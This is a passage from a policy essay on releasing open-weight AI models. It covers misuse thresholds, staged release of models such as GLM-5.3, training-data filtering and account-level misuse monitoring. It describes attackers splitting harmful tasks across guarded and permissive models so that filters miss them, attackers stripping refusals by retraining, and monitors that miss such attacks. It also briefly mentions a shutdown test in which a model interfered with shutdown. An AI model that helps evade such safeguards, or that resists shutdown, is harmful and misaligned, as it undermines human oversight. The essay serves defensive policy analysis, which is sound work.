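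Even this would be more than most Chinese releases offer. The Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

The levels are also badly suited to combined misuse. In the 2024 code experiment, Mistral 7B alone did slightly worse than Mixtral alone, so if Mixtral had been released first, Mistral 7B would have counted as L1 and gone through DeepSeek's least demanding procedure. But publishing it would have raised the best rate by 18 points for people who already had Mixtral and Claude 3 Opus.

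### Why open weights should cross the line sooner

The framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai in November 2026 uses the same red lines as DeepSeek's policy. Both take them from an earlier document by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Tse and colleagues add yellow lines, which are early warnings that a developer should strengthen its precautions. They consider four things when deciding where these lines should fall for an open-weight model.

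Deployment environment means where, how and under what oversight people use the model. The developer of a closed model can set the same rules for everyone, but an open-weight model may run anywhere from a hospital's computers to an unsupervised laptop. Threat source means whoever or whatever could cause the harm. Published weights are available to every kind of attacker. Enabling capability means the abilities that make an attack possible, as revealed by worst-case testing. Tse and colleagues pay special attention to bottleneck capabilities, those whose absence would stop an attack. The last consideration, societal resilience, is how well a society can withstand and recover from harm, which improves when, for example, companies that make DNA screen their orders.

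The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when its release would create more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no numbers or formula for deciding this and recommend an overall judgement.

The safety gap measured by Dombrowski and colleagues shows how much it can matter whether a model's weights are open or closed. If a threshold were set at 0.5 on their scale of effective dangerous capability, the largest Llama 3 model would fall well below it as a closed model whose safeguards hold, but would exceed it as an open model. At the highest compliance they measured, even the smallest Llama would slightly exceed it.

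A developer that has measured a model with its refusals removed should not also lower the threshold on the grounds that attackers can remove them, because that counts the same danger twice. Tse and colleagues avoid this by applying their lower threshold to the model's capability as released. There is still some reason to be stricter with open weights after a worst-case test, because the developer cannot respond to misuse that the test failed to predict.

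The developer then puts the model in one of three zones. A green model can have a full open release, provided the risk stays acceptable even for versions that people have altered to do harm. A yellow model should have a restricted or staged release, and a red one should stay unpublished while the developer evaluates it again. If evidence that a model is red appears only after publication, the developer has to rely on other people's defences.

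Resilience is the hardest part to apply. Tse and colleagues would judge it for the society that receives the model, at the time of release. But published weights reach every society, including those with weak defences, and stay available for years. A cautious developer would have to consider the least protected place where an attack could do serious damage. Openness can also improve resilience because defenders get the model, but Tse and colleagues accept that this helps only if defences improve faster than attackers do.

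The framework does not examine loss of control as a risk of open release, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. DeepSeek does include it. Concordia AI's own shutdown test gives some support to DeepSeek's choice, because filters made interference with shutdown rarer and a downloaded copy runs without them. One test of one model is weak evidence, but it suggests the question is still open.

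### Rivals' releases and the drift of thresholds

A threshold defined relative to other models moves when those models change. Suppose developers may publish any model that adds no more than 2 percentage points to the highest misuse rate people can already reach. Ten releases that each add 2 points could raise the rate from 30% to 50% without breaking the rule, although the rule would have blocked a single release with the same effect. A company could get around the rule by publishing ten intermediate versions of one model. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that small increases in risk can accumulate in this way, and Tse and colleagues repeat the warning for open weights.

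DeepSeek's levels also shift over time, but in a different way. An L1 model is by definition weaker than the strongest open-weight model, so releasing one cannot raise the standard for models used alone. Releasing an L2 or L3 model can, and every model weaker than it then counts as L1. The red lines slow this shift at L2 and L3 because they do not depend on what rivals have published, but at L1 the only check is the standard safety evaluation. If a company with no policy published a model that crossed a red line, DeepSeek could treat anything slightly weaker as an ordinary release.

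The clause that let OpenAI relax its protections after a rival's release can also cause drift. It requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, which limits a race to the bottom between two companies with the same rule, because neither may become less careful than the other. But a third company with no safeguards could still give both a reason to relax, and if they judge each change separately, small increases in risk can accumulate here too.

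If a rival's model turns out to be more harmful than expected, a closed developer can restore its own protections, but a developer that published weights because the rival did cannot. It may never even find out that it made a mistake. Tse and colleagues cite Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework as an example of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped. A rule tied to rivals' releases may therefore be tolerable for a closed model, but it is much harder to defend for an open-weight one.

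One way to stop the drift is to cap the total. If no release may take the best misuse rate above 40%, the first five releases in the example go ahead and the sixth does not. This is unfair to the sixth developer, whose model adds no more than the others did. And if a company ignores the cap and publishes a model that takes the rate to 45%, a simple cap would block every later model, including those that add nothing.

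Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review whether the overall trend in capability has changed where the threshold should be. These reviews would also let developers relax the threshold when defences improve, so a limit chosen in 2026 need not still apply in 2030. The weakness is that, with ten releases and one review a year, all 20 points would be permanent before anyone reconsidered the rule.

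Some developers would accept the drift because withholding one model changes little. They are right when people can already download a near-copy, since withholding the model would then deprive users of something without making anyone safer. But in the example, each release adds 2 points that withholding it would have prevented. The rule keeps each developer's contribution small but doesn't limit the total.

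### A threshold that counts combinations

Neither DeepSeek's policy, as the press describes it, nor the framework of Tse and colleagues sets a threshold for models used together, though both come close in places. According to 刘, DeepSeek accepts that risk depends on the resources a model can draw on as well as its own abilities, and another model could be such a resource. Tse and colleagues list distillation and merging (combining the weights of two models) among the ways an attacker might defeat safeguards. But they treat the second model as a tool for altering the first and do not consider what the two could do when used together.

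A threshold for combinations could use v(S), the best misuse rate that testers reach with a set of models S. Let S be the models available on the day of release and S₀ those available at the last yearly review. Let T be a cap on the misuse rate, and d the rise that the rule allows between reviews. The developer would withhold the weights of a new model m if all three of these were true in any risk area:

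v(S ∪ {m}) > T

v(S ∪ {m}) > v(S₀) + d

v(S ∪ {m}) > v(S)

In a company's policy, this might read: "We will test the model, with its refusals removed, alongside the guarded models people are most likely to use with it. We will not publish the weights if the best combination's score exceeds our cap, has risen too far since our last review, and is higher than the score of any combination without our model."

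The second condition controls the drift because, once the rate has reached the cap, releases that follow the rule can raise it by at most d between reviews, however many there are. The third condition allows near-copies. In practice, testers would need a margin for error before deciding that a model had added anything, and this would allow a little drift.

Critics could object that such a threshold would block nearly every capable open-weight model, because a competent permissive model is useful to almost anyone who also has a guarded one. The biology scores reported by Brown and colleagues allow a rough check. Suppose T is 60%, d is 2 points, and people already have the small Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 50.6% when paired with GPT-5 and 82.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows what each of four larger models would add if it were released next. Figures are in per cent or percentage points.

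| Open-weight model | Alone | With GPT-5 | Added if GPT-5 is the only guarded model | Added if Gemini 2.5 is also available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34 | 71 | 20 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 50 | 76 | 25 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68 | 78 | 27 | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 73 | 22 | 3 |

If GPT-5 is the only guarded model, the objection holds. A 60% cap on each model alone would block only the last two, while the threshold for combinations blocks all four. If one company published Qwen2.5-72B anyway, the other three would add nothing and could be published too. But if every company obeyed the rule, each new model would be measured against the same low baseline, and none of the four would be published.

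If Gemini 2.5 is also available, the threshold has almost no effect. The existing pair already exceeds the cap, and none of the four models adds more than 6 points, a difference that could easily be chance with only 50 questions. So an open developer's freedom to publish would depend on how well Google guards Gemini. The stricter calculation, which assumes that closed developers have fixed their known weaknesses, avoids this dependence but blocks far more releases.

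The result also depends on the task. The same 60% cap would have blocked none of the models in the 2024 code and hacking experiments, where the best pairs reached 49.7% and 21.5%. A threshold based on multiple-choice questions would block many useful models to prevent answers that may not help anyone do harm. It would make more sense to apply the threshold only to complete tasks with severe consequences, such as carrying out a whole network attack, and to have experts check the results. Nobody has published enough tests of pairs on such tasks to tell how many current models the threshold would block.

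DeepSeek's policy allows developers to remove a blocked model's dangerous knowledge so that it can be released, but this would not always make the model safe to release. Qwen2.5-7B usually got these biology questions wrong by itself, but GPT-5 supplied much of the knowledge it lacked. Developers can also withhold a model's weights and still give people access to it. DeepSeek can offer a model as a service when it fails the test for open release, and Tse and colleagues recommend staged or restricted access for models in the yellow zone.

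## Choosing what to release, to whom and in what order

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still let people use the model in other ways, and one that plans to publish them can still choose who gets the model first. These choices determine how much misuse the developer can notice and stop, and how people can misuse the model in combination with other models.

### The options between closed and open

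| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | Likely part in combined misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners | Organisations the developer picks | Monitor, restrict and withdraw access | Small, unless someone abuses a partner's account |
| Hosted service | Any customer | Filter, monitor, ban and update | Guarded partner |
| Hosted retraining | Customers, who can also adapt the model | Monitor, ban and delete adapted versions | Guarded partner whose refusals a customer may weaken |
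| Download for approved users | Applicants who accept the terms | Turn applicants down, sue those who break the terms | As for public weights, if one copy leaks |
| Public weights | Anyone | Almost nothing | Permissive partner, once someone removes the refusals |
| Public weights with a capability left out | Anyone | Almost nothing | Permissive partner that needs help with the missing part |

Anthropic has limited access to its closed model, Mythos Preview, to vetted partners. According to Kumari, trusted defenders have used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The drawback is that the developer decides who counts as a defender. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need the model as much as a large company does, but is less likely to be invited.

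Opening a capable hosted model to all customers gives far more people access to it, including some who will use it for the harmless-looking part of a harmful task. Attackers can therefore use it in combination with other models, even if its safeguards work perfectly.

Hosted retraining lets customers adapt a model while the weights stay on the provider's machines. Thinking Machines, an American company, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that this captures most of the benefits of openness. It concedes that hosted retraining allows worse misuse than a service without retraining, but says the provider can still watch for misuse and revoke access. The company sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has an interest in the argument, but its point about revoking access is sound.

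Approved downloads are the weakest of the restricted options because they depend on every recipient keeping the files private. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone posted the weights online.

In a staged release, a developer goes through several of these options in turn. OpenAI did a version of this in 2019, when it published four sizes of its GPT-2 model over nine months, smallest first, while looking for signs of misuse.

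### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model's cyber capability grew faster than the company had expected. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, scored 24.4%. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

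It is less clear who else could use the model in those two weeks. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a limited release to trusted partners, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model as available through Z.ai's paid service, with subscriptions from $18 a month. Both accounts can be true if the partners had fuller access and ordinary customers used the model with the service's safeguards. In that case, an attacker could already have used the safeguarded GLM-5.3 in combination with another model, and the delay affected only the weights.

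Z.ai had also worked with Chinese security teams to look for flaws in open-source software. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that, after expert review, they had identified 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. Of these, 1,097 were medium to high severity, though Axios calls them critical and high. According to baeke.info (2026), Z.ai had made 53 of the flaws public at launch and was keeping the other 2,383 under embargo while it notified the affected projects. It also offered to scan open-source maintainers' code with a GLM model.

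noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that the weights were released on 25 August, eleven days after the launch and three days ahead of schedule. People had downloaded them 94,403 times by 2 September. The licence requires any company that hosts the model for others and has more than $10 billion in yearly revenue to pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. This review could improve safeguards at the largest hosting companies, but it does not affect people who run private copies.

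Z.ai did not apply the same delay to the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company had already published Flash's weights while the larger model's were still to come. Flash had 441,348 downloads by 2 September, almost five times as many as the larger model, and its licence has no security clause. Anthropic later gave Flash public information about two known browser flaws, and the model combined them into a working attack. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Anthropic is a competitor of Z.ai, and one success doesn't show how often Flash would succeed. Still, the result suggests that Flash needed a delay too. A developer with several versions of a model should decide on a delay for each one separately.

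Before it had finished the safety tests, Z.ai announced when it would publish the weights. The announcement made it harder to postpone the release after a bad result. Thinking Machines says that a model should move to the next stage only when the evidence supports it, and that the stages need not end in open weights. It admits that it has not yet worked out what evidence would be enough, and without such a standard, a staged release is hard to tell apart from a delay.

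### What a delay buys

During a restricted stage, defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have the weights. The benefit depends on how quickly they work. As an illustration, suppose they fix half of the known flaws every 30 days. This rate is invented. After t days, the share still open is

(1/2)^(t/30),

so 60 days of restricted access leave a quarter open. The table applies the same rate to 2,436 flaws, the number Z.ai found. The last column adds a second assumption, that defenders know about only 60% of the flaws an attacker could find with the model.

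| Days of restricted access | Known flaws still open | Out of 2,436 | All findable flaws still open, if defenders know 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2,436 | 100% |
| 14 | 72% | 1,763 | 83% |
| 30 | 50% | 1,218 | 70% |
| 60 | 25% | 609 | 55% |
| 90 | 13% | 305 | 48% |
| 180 | 2% | 38 | 41% |

On these assumptions, a two-week delay achieves little. Z.ai may have started notifying projects well before the launch, in which case the projects had more than two weeks. The launch figures don't show whether it did, because a project can fix a flaw while the details are still under embargo.

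Each extra month also helps less than the month before. Waiting from day 60 to day 90 fixes another 12 or 13 of every 100 known flaws, but flaws defenders have missed stay open however long the developer waits. After two months, finding more flaws may therefore help more than allowing extra time to fix known ones. This favors admitting more defenders early, although each new partner is another possible source of leaks.

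A fix protects only the people who install it, and it also shows attackers where the flaw was. That is how GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox in Epoch AI's test. A developer that publishes weights just after many fixes are released could make the following days more dangerous, so the restricted stage has to last until most users have updated.

Rivals also limit what a delay can achieve. If another company will publish an equally capable model in 60 days, a developer that waits 180 days gets at most 60 days of protection. Waiting the other 120 days changes little, unless the two models would be more dangerous together than either is alone.

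Staged release helps less in biology than in computer security, because nobody can send out a fix for human vulnerability to a virus. Defenders could use the delay to improve the screening of DNA orders or to prepare vaccines, but much of that work takes longer than a few months.

A period of monitored public use also gives the developer evidence about misuse, but that evidence comes from people who know they are using someone else's service, with its refusals in place. Attackers may behave differently once they have a private copy of the model.

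However well a developer prepares, it cannot take back the weights once it has published them. Programmers will write new software with new flaws after the release, and attackers will be able to use the old weights to look for those flaws. Staging the release reduces the number of targets on the day the weights are published, but it does not give the developer any more control afterwards.

### Four other decisions

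Other developers made different choices in the second half of 2026.

| Model and developer | What the developer did | Evidence it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling, Thinking Machines (July) | Published the weights | Its own tests and those of four outside organisations |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot (October) | Removed cyber training material, said it would publish the weights by 4 November | One internal cyber test |
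| Hy4, Tencent (November) | Left out material on attacks, promised the weights for later | Internal tests, with a report to follow |
| Qwen4-Max, Alibaba (November) | Offered a service only, promised smaller open-weight models | No stated reason for withholding the weights |

Thinking Machines gives the fullest account. It tested Inkling and a smaller version on dangerous knowledge, on practical tasks and on harmful requests in 17 languages. Outside testers looked at general misuse, vulnerable users, weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control. The company then retrained both models to comply with harmful requests, found that they remained comparable to existing open-weight models, and concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. This is a reasonable basis for publishing a model that is some way behind the frontier. However, OpenAI went further when it tested gpt-oss, also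 training the model to be better at harmful tasks. Thinking Machines describes no test of Inkling combined with another model, so its conclusion covers only Inkling used alone.

Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and from the simulated tasks used in its later training. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It failed twice as often as that version but still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures. An attacker who can try again may recover much of the difference. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 81% of the time would succeed at least once in two attempts 96% of the time. The true figure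 would be lower because some tasks are too hard for the model, and trying them again would not help.

Moonshot said that it aims not to publish weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could meet this aim even if each release were the most dangerous open-weight model so far. Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to have less cyber capability than it could have had, but more than the model Moonshot had already published.

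Tencent limited Hy4's cyber training to defensive uses, such as finding and fixing flaws. *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, by Sunil and Baptista, reports that the company left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing systems for weaknesses. Leaving out the last of these also limits legitimate use, because companies hire people to test their own systems this way. Tencent's specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software. The strength of that finding will depend on the promised report and on whether the specialists retrained the model as an attacker would.

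Alibaba's decision is the hardest to interpret. Ding and Anderson discuss it alongside the cyber restrictions at Tencent and Moonshot, after a Chinese government proposal to restrict exports of such technology. But Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* gives no reason for withholding the weights. In July, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8*, Alibaba said the weights of Qwen 3.8, an equally large model, were coming "soon". The same article said Moonshot was turning interest in Kimi K3 into paying customers while people waited for its weights. So a company can have a commercial reason to delay or withhold weights, and outsiders shouldn't assume the reason was safety.

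Alibaba can still restrict Qwen4-Max because it keeps the model on a service. In a combination, Qwen4-Max can serve as the guarded model, and the smaller models that Alibaba has promised could become permissive ones. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) notes that the company has announced neither their sizes nor a date. A smaller model is not necessarily safer in the permissive role, as the 2024 experiments with Mistral 7B showed.

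### Safeguards inside the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can rely only on safeguards built into those weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025) provides the best evidence for filtering the training data. The researchers used a multi-stage filter to remove text related to biological threats, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. To simulate an attack, they retrained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of such text, in as many as 10,000 steps. The models showed substantial resistance, which lasted more than ten times as long as that of models protected by methods applied after the main training. The filtering did not measurably harm their other abilities.

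That is a strong result compared with the alternatives, but 300 million tokens is not much for a serious attacker. Using the rule of six operations per weight per token, the retraining took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one modern data-centre processor can do in less than a day. An attacker's main difficulty would be finding enough accurate text, and a state weapons programme may have its own. The models were also far smaller than GLM-5.3, which has about 750 billion weights. Thinking Machines warns that a more capable model may be able to work out what the filter removed, but says this is still an open question.

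O'Brien and colleagues report another limit, which matters more for combined misuse. The filtered models had not learned the dangerous material, but they could use it when someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool that found it.

With tamper-resistant training, the developer instead leaves the knowledge in the model and trains it to resist later attempts to bring out harmful behaviour. The published claims for such methods have not held up well. Qi, Wei and colleagues retested two of them in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (December 2024) and found that small changes in how an attacker retrained the model could defeat protection that had looked durable. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues wrote that existing methods had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. Thinking Machines, writing in 2026, does not count refusals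 as a durable safeguard for open weights.

GLM-5.3 is a recent example of how quickly ordinary refusals can be removed. Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights for two weeks, partly to strengthen the model's safeguards, but Kumari reports that several developers released altered versions within days of the launch. In Anthropic's tests, altering the model cut its refusal rate from above 90% to about 3% on one set of harmful requests and 2% on another. Nothing suggests that Z.ai had used tamper-resistant training, so this is not evidence against those newer methods. But it suggests that any strengthening Z.ai did during the delay held up the removal of the safeguards very little.

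Filtering also has to cover every stage of training. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all the improvement to later training on simulated tasks. So a developer could carefully filter the text used to train the base model and then teach the model to attack software anyway. Moonshot avoided this mistake by removing cyber material from both stages. But GLM-5.3 also shows that later training can add a great deal of cyber ability to a finished model within two months. Someone with Z.ai's resources could presumably add that ability to weights another developer had released without it. Most attackers have far fewer resources, but one well-funded group could do the work and share the result.

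### When another model supplies what is missing

Leaving a capability out of open weights protects people only if attackers can't easily get it elsewhere. That depends on which other models have the capability and whether attackers can obtain it from them.

If only guarded models have the relevant knowledge, an attacker has to get it through requests that look harmless. The biology test by Brown and colleagues gives a rough idea of how well this works. The small Qwen2.5-7B can stand in for a model without the knowledge, and Qwen3-235B for one that has it. The small model scored about 22 points lower than the large one when they were paired with GPT-5, but only 3 points lower when they were paired with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is less well guarded.

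These differences probably overstate the protection that filtering gives, because Qwen2.5-7B is weaker than Qwen3-235B in general, not only in biology. A large model with filtered training data would make better use of GPT-5's help than Qwen2.5-7B does. But in this case filtering also means that the attacker has to go through a service whose developer can monitor requests and close accounts, instead of working entirely on a private machine.

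If a permissive model already has a capability, filtering another model protects very little. This is roughly the situation in computer security. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks, and GLM-5.3 is much better at developing them. Someone who has downloaded both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro can give GLM the steps that Kimi does badly, and no company will see the requests. Moonshot can't reduce what GLM-5.3 already makes possible by filtering Kimi, but it can still keep Kimi from adding much to it.

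It also matters whether the attacker is missing a fact or a skill. One model can pass a fact to another in a sentence, but a model with the skill to keep an attack going through 32 steps has to carry out those steps itself. A gap in biological knowledge may therefore be easier to fill from a guarded model, a little at a time, than a gap in hacking skill. Filling the hacking gap takes a capable model that won't refuse, and anyone has been able to download one since August 2026.

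Filtering would achieve more if most developers did it. If all later open-weight models left out offensive cyber skill, GLM-5.3 would remain the strongest permissive partner for attacks. Its weights would stay as they were in August 2026 while defenders moved on to better models, although new harnesses could still make it more capable. A single developer that published a stronger unfiltered model would undo much of this benefit. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that filtering is a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but that no method removes the risk completely. His assessment seems fair for the field as a whole, but the benefit of filtering any one release depends heavily on what others have already published.

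A developer can measure this benefit before release. Moonshot has two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one with the cyber material and one without, which score 9.5 points apart when tested alone. Moonshot could test both versions again with GLM-5.3 as a partner, and then with a guarded frontier model. If the difference stayed near 9.5 points, the filtering would still be effective against combined misuse. If it fell close to zero with GLM-5.3, the filtering would offer almost no protection on that test against anyone who had downloaded both models.

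## Watching for misuse after release

After a model is released, people will use it in ways its developer did not test, alongside models that did not exist when it was tested, and someone has to watch for harmful use. The provider of a closed model can do this when the model is used alone, because every request passes through the provider's machines. But when a person splits a task between a guarded model and a permissive one, no single observer has all the evidence.

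| Observer | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a closed model | Requests and answers, and the account behind them | Anything the person does with other models |
| Company that runs open-weight models for customers | The same, if it keeps records | The same |
| Site that shares weights, such as Hugging Face | Downloads, and altered copies that people publish | Everything people do after the download |
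| Cloud firm that rents out computers | Who the customer is and how hard the machines are working | Usually, what the machines are working on |
| Developer of an open-weight model | What people publish or report about the model | Nearly all use |
| Victims, and the security firms they hire | The results of an attack | Often, which models helped |

If someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, nobody else can see how they use it. The provider of the guarded model therefore has the best view of combined misuse, even though the requests it receives look harmless. How much it can learn from them depends on whether it examines them one at a time or together.

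### From single requests to whole accounts

Most filters check one request or one conversation, while account-level monitoring checks an account's whole history for misuse. Brown and colleagues, who paired guarded models with a small Qwen model in their biology test, also measured how much account-level monitoring helps a provider.

The researchers took the harmful questions from the set they had built for that test. GPT-4.1 had written these by making the questions in an existing test more harmful. For comparison, the researchers used questions that guarded models almost always answer, taken from the existing test. A small model split both kinds of question into parts, and a detector then had to tell which kind a part came from.

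The results are AUC scores, which here give the chance that the detector rates a random part of a harmful question as more suspicious than a random part of a harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama Guard 3 8B, a small open-weight filter from Meta, scored 0.60 on the divided questions, barely better than guessing. It scored 0.71 on direct attacks, which reveal more of their purpose. Training it on a fifth of the examples raised its score to 0.76 on the divided questions and 0.89 on direct attacks.

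Brown and colleagues tested account-level monitoring on simulated accounts with 10 to 400 requests each. The system scored every request and kept up to 30 of the most suspicious, however old they were. A second model then read these together and judged the account.

| Model that makes the judgement | AUC, single requests | AUC, whole accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on examples | 0.76 | 0.79 |
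| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model gained far more, probably because it was better at working out how the requests fitted together. A score of 0.86 is high enough for choosing which accounts a person should review first, but far too low for closing accounts automatically. False alarms rose considerably when only a small share of an account's requests was harmful.

The harmless requests also came from a test of hazardous knowledge, which makes this comparison harder than real use in one respect. Most customers never ask about such topics, so their requests should be easier to clear. Biologists' requests would be harder to clear than most, because their ordinary work resembles the harmless half of this test. But the same small model wrote all the divided requests, for both training and testing, which makes them easier to detect than the much more varied requests of real people.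 The method also assumes that the provider can link all of a person's requests to one account.

### Later tests

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) changed the monitor to look for the components of an attack. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack. A model then reads the answers an account has received and adds any components they contain to a running list. When the list covers enough of an attack, the system flags the account. Isak and Dressman argue that the answers are better evidence than the requests, because people can easily lie about why they are asking.

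The researchers tested nine closed models on two harmful tasks. On average, the models gave substantial help in 19% of attempts when given the whole task at once, 26% when given it in steps within one conversation, and 37% when given each step in a separate conversation. Separating the steps made no meaningful difference for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then compared three detectors on 336 scenarios.

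| Detector | Attacks caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each conversation separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages from all conversations | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | About 95% |

The last figure follows from Magnet's published overall score. Most of the improvement came simply from looking across conversations. If half of the scenarios were attacks, the three-point gap between the last two detectors is about five cases, so Magnet's own design may have added little in this comparison.

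Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have listed in advance, and the test kept each attack within one account and one family of models. If a permissive model produces some of an attack's components, the guarded model's provider never sees them and cannot match the full list. The provider could instead list only the components that require a capable model, and flag accounts that collect those. This would catch more combined misuse, but it would also flag more honest customers, because those components often have other uses.

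A monitor also has to flag misuse in time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested this in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, using about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents (models that act through tools such as email). In each harmful transcript, they marked the stretch from the agent's first harmful act to the act that completed the harm. Monitors that judged the agent's actions separated harmful divided tasks from harmless ones well, with AUCs of about 0.95 for the best. But their first flag fell within the marked stretch in only 33–50% of harmful transcripts. Most of the other first flags came too early, often during preparation that was harmless in itself.

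Whether an early flag is a mistake depends on what the provider does with it. A system that automatically stops the agent would interrupt a lot of innocent work, whereas a human reviewer might find the warning useful. The same applies to flags on refusals. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, most monitors still flagged 28–48% of the transcripts, and Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms. But for account-level monitoring, a refused request is evidence about the person who made it. In combined misuse, it may be the only openly harmful request the provider ever receives, because the person can then take that part of the task to a permissive model.

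The 0.95 is much higher than anything Brown and colleagues found, but it applies to an easier problem. The transcripts contain the whole task, including the harmful acts. In combined misuse, those acts may happen on a model that the provider can't observe. The transcripts are also synthetic, with a single Gemma model writing all the agents' messages and tool results. Brown and colleagues' lower figures are the better guide to combined misuse, because their detector saw only the parts an attacker would send to the guarded model.

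### Why most flagged accounts are innocent

All these tests contain far more misuse than a real service does. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to a misuser, and that a monitor catches 99% of misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The share of flagged accounts that are true cases is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of misusers, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Among 100,000 accounts, the monitor flags the one misuser almost every time, along with about 1,000 honest customers. Only about one flagged account in 1,000 is a true case, even though the monitor sounds 99% accurate. The table keeps the same detection rate and changes the rate of false alarms.

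| False-alarm rate | Honest accounts flagged, out of 100,000 | True cases among flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | About 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | 10 | About 1 in 11 |
| 0.001% | 1 | About 1 in 2 |

The 10% in the first row is the rate that Pramod and colleagues allowed their monitors. If half of Magnet's test scenarios were attacks, its false-alarm rate was about 3.6%. At that rate, it would flag about 3,600 honest accounts in 100,000 and have a three-in-four chance of catching the one misuser. Fewer than one in 4,000 of its flags would be correct, compared with about 95% in the test.

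A provider that wants to reduce its reviewers' work therefore gains more from cutting false alarms than from catching slightly more misusers. One way is to check flagged accounts a second time. If the second check also caught 99% of misusers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest customers, and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, only about ten honest accounts would remain flagged. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because a virologist wrongly flagged by the first check will probably be flagged by the second as well. Knowing who the customer is would help more in such cases, since a university laboratory has an obvious reason to ask about viruses.

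The provider can also match its response to how confident it is that an account is being misused. A weak signal might justify a closer look at the account or tighter limits on a few topics, and the provider could close accounts only after a person has reviewed them. This matters particularly for combined misuse, where the provider of the guarded model sees only weak signals even when its suspicion is right.

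### Privacy and shared signals

Account-level monitoring requires a provider to store customers' requests and link them over weeks or months. Brown and colleagues' system stores up to 30 requests per account, a small part of a long history, but these may well include the most sensitive ones. Magnet could in principle keep only the list of components and delete the conversations. But then a reviewer would have no conversations to read before deciding whether to close the account, and a customer who appealed would have no record to cite.

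Some customers will leave if they feel watched, and the obvious alternative is an open-weight model on their own machine. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that closing access to open models moves the security problem into less visible places. People who already run a model privately are hard to see anyway, so the argument is stronger for users of hosted services, where a provider that monitors too aggressively could drive away the accounts it wants to observe.

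Companies could piece together some of the divided evidence by sharing signals. For example, each company held part of the record of the likely Russian operation that used ChatGPT with another company's video generator. Anthropic drew on other companies' observations when it traced the accounts behind the alleged copying of Claude. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through details such as payment methods or devices, which would also help companies recognise a shared customer.

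Sharing flags works only if there is a second company to share them with. It could help when someone uses two closed models, or a closed model and an open-weight one that a hosting company runs, but not when the permissive model runs on private hardware. Sharing also spreads mistakes. If a company flags 1,000 honest customers for every real case of misuse and shares all its flags, those customers could lose access to several services at once. It would be safer to share only cases that a person has confirmed, along with descriptions of the methods, which need not identify anyone.

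### Downloads, altered copies and licences

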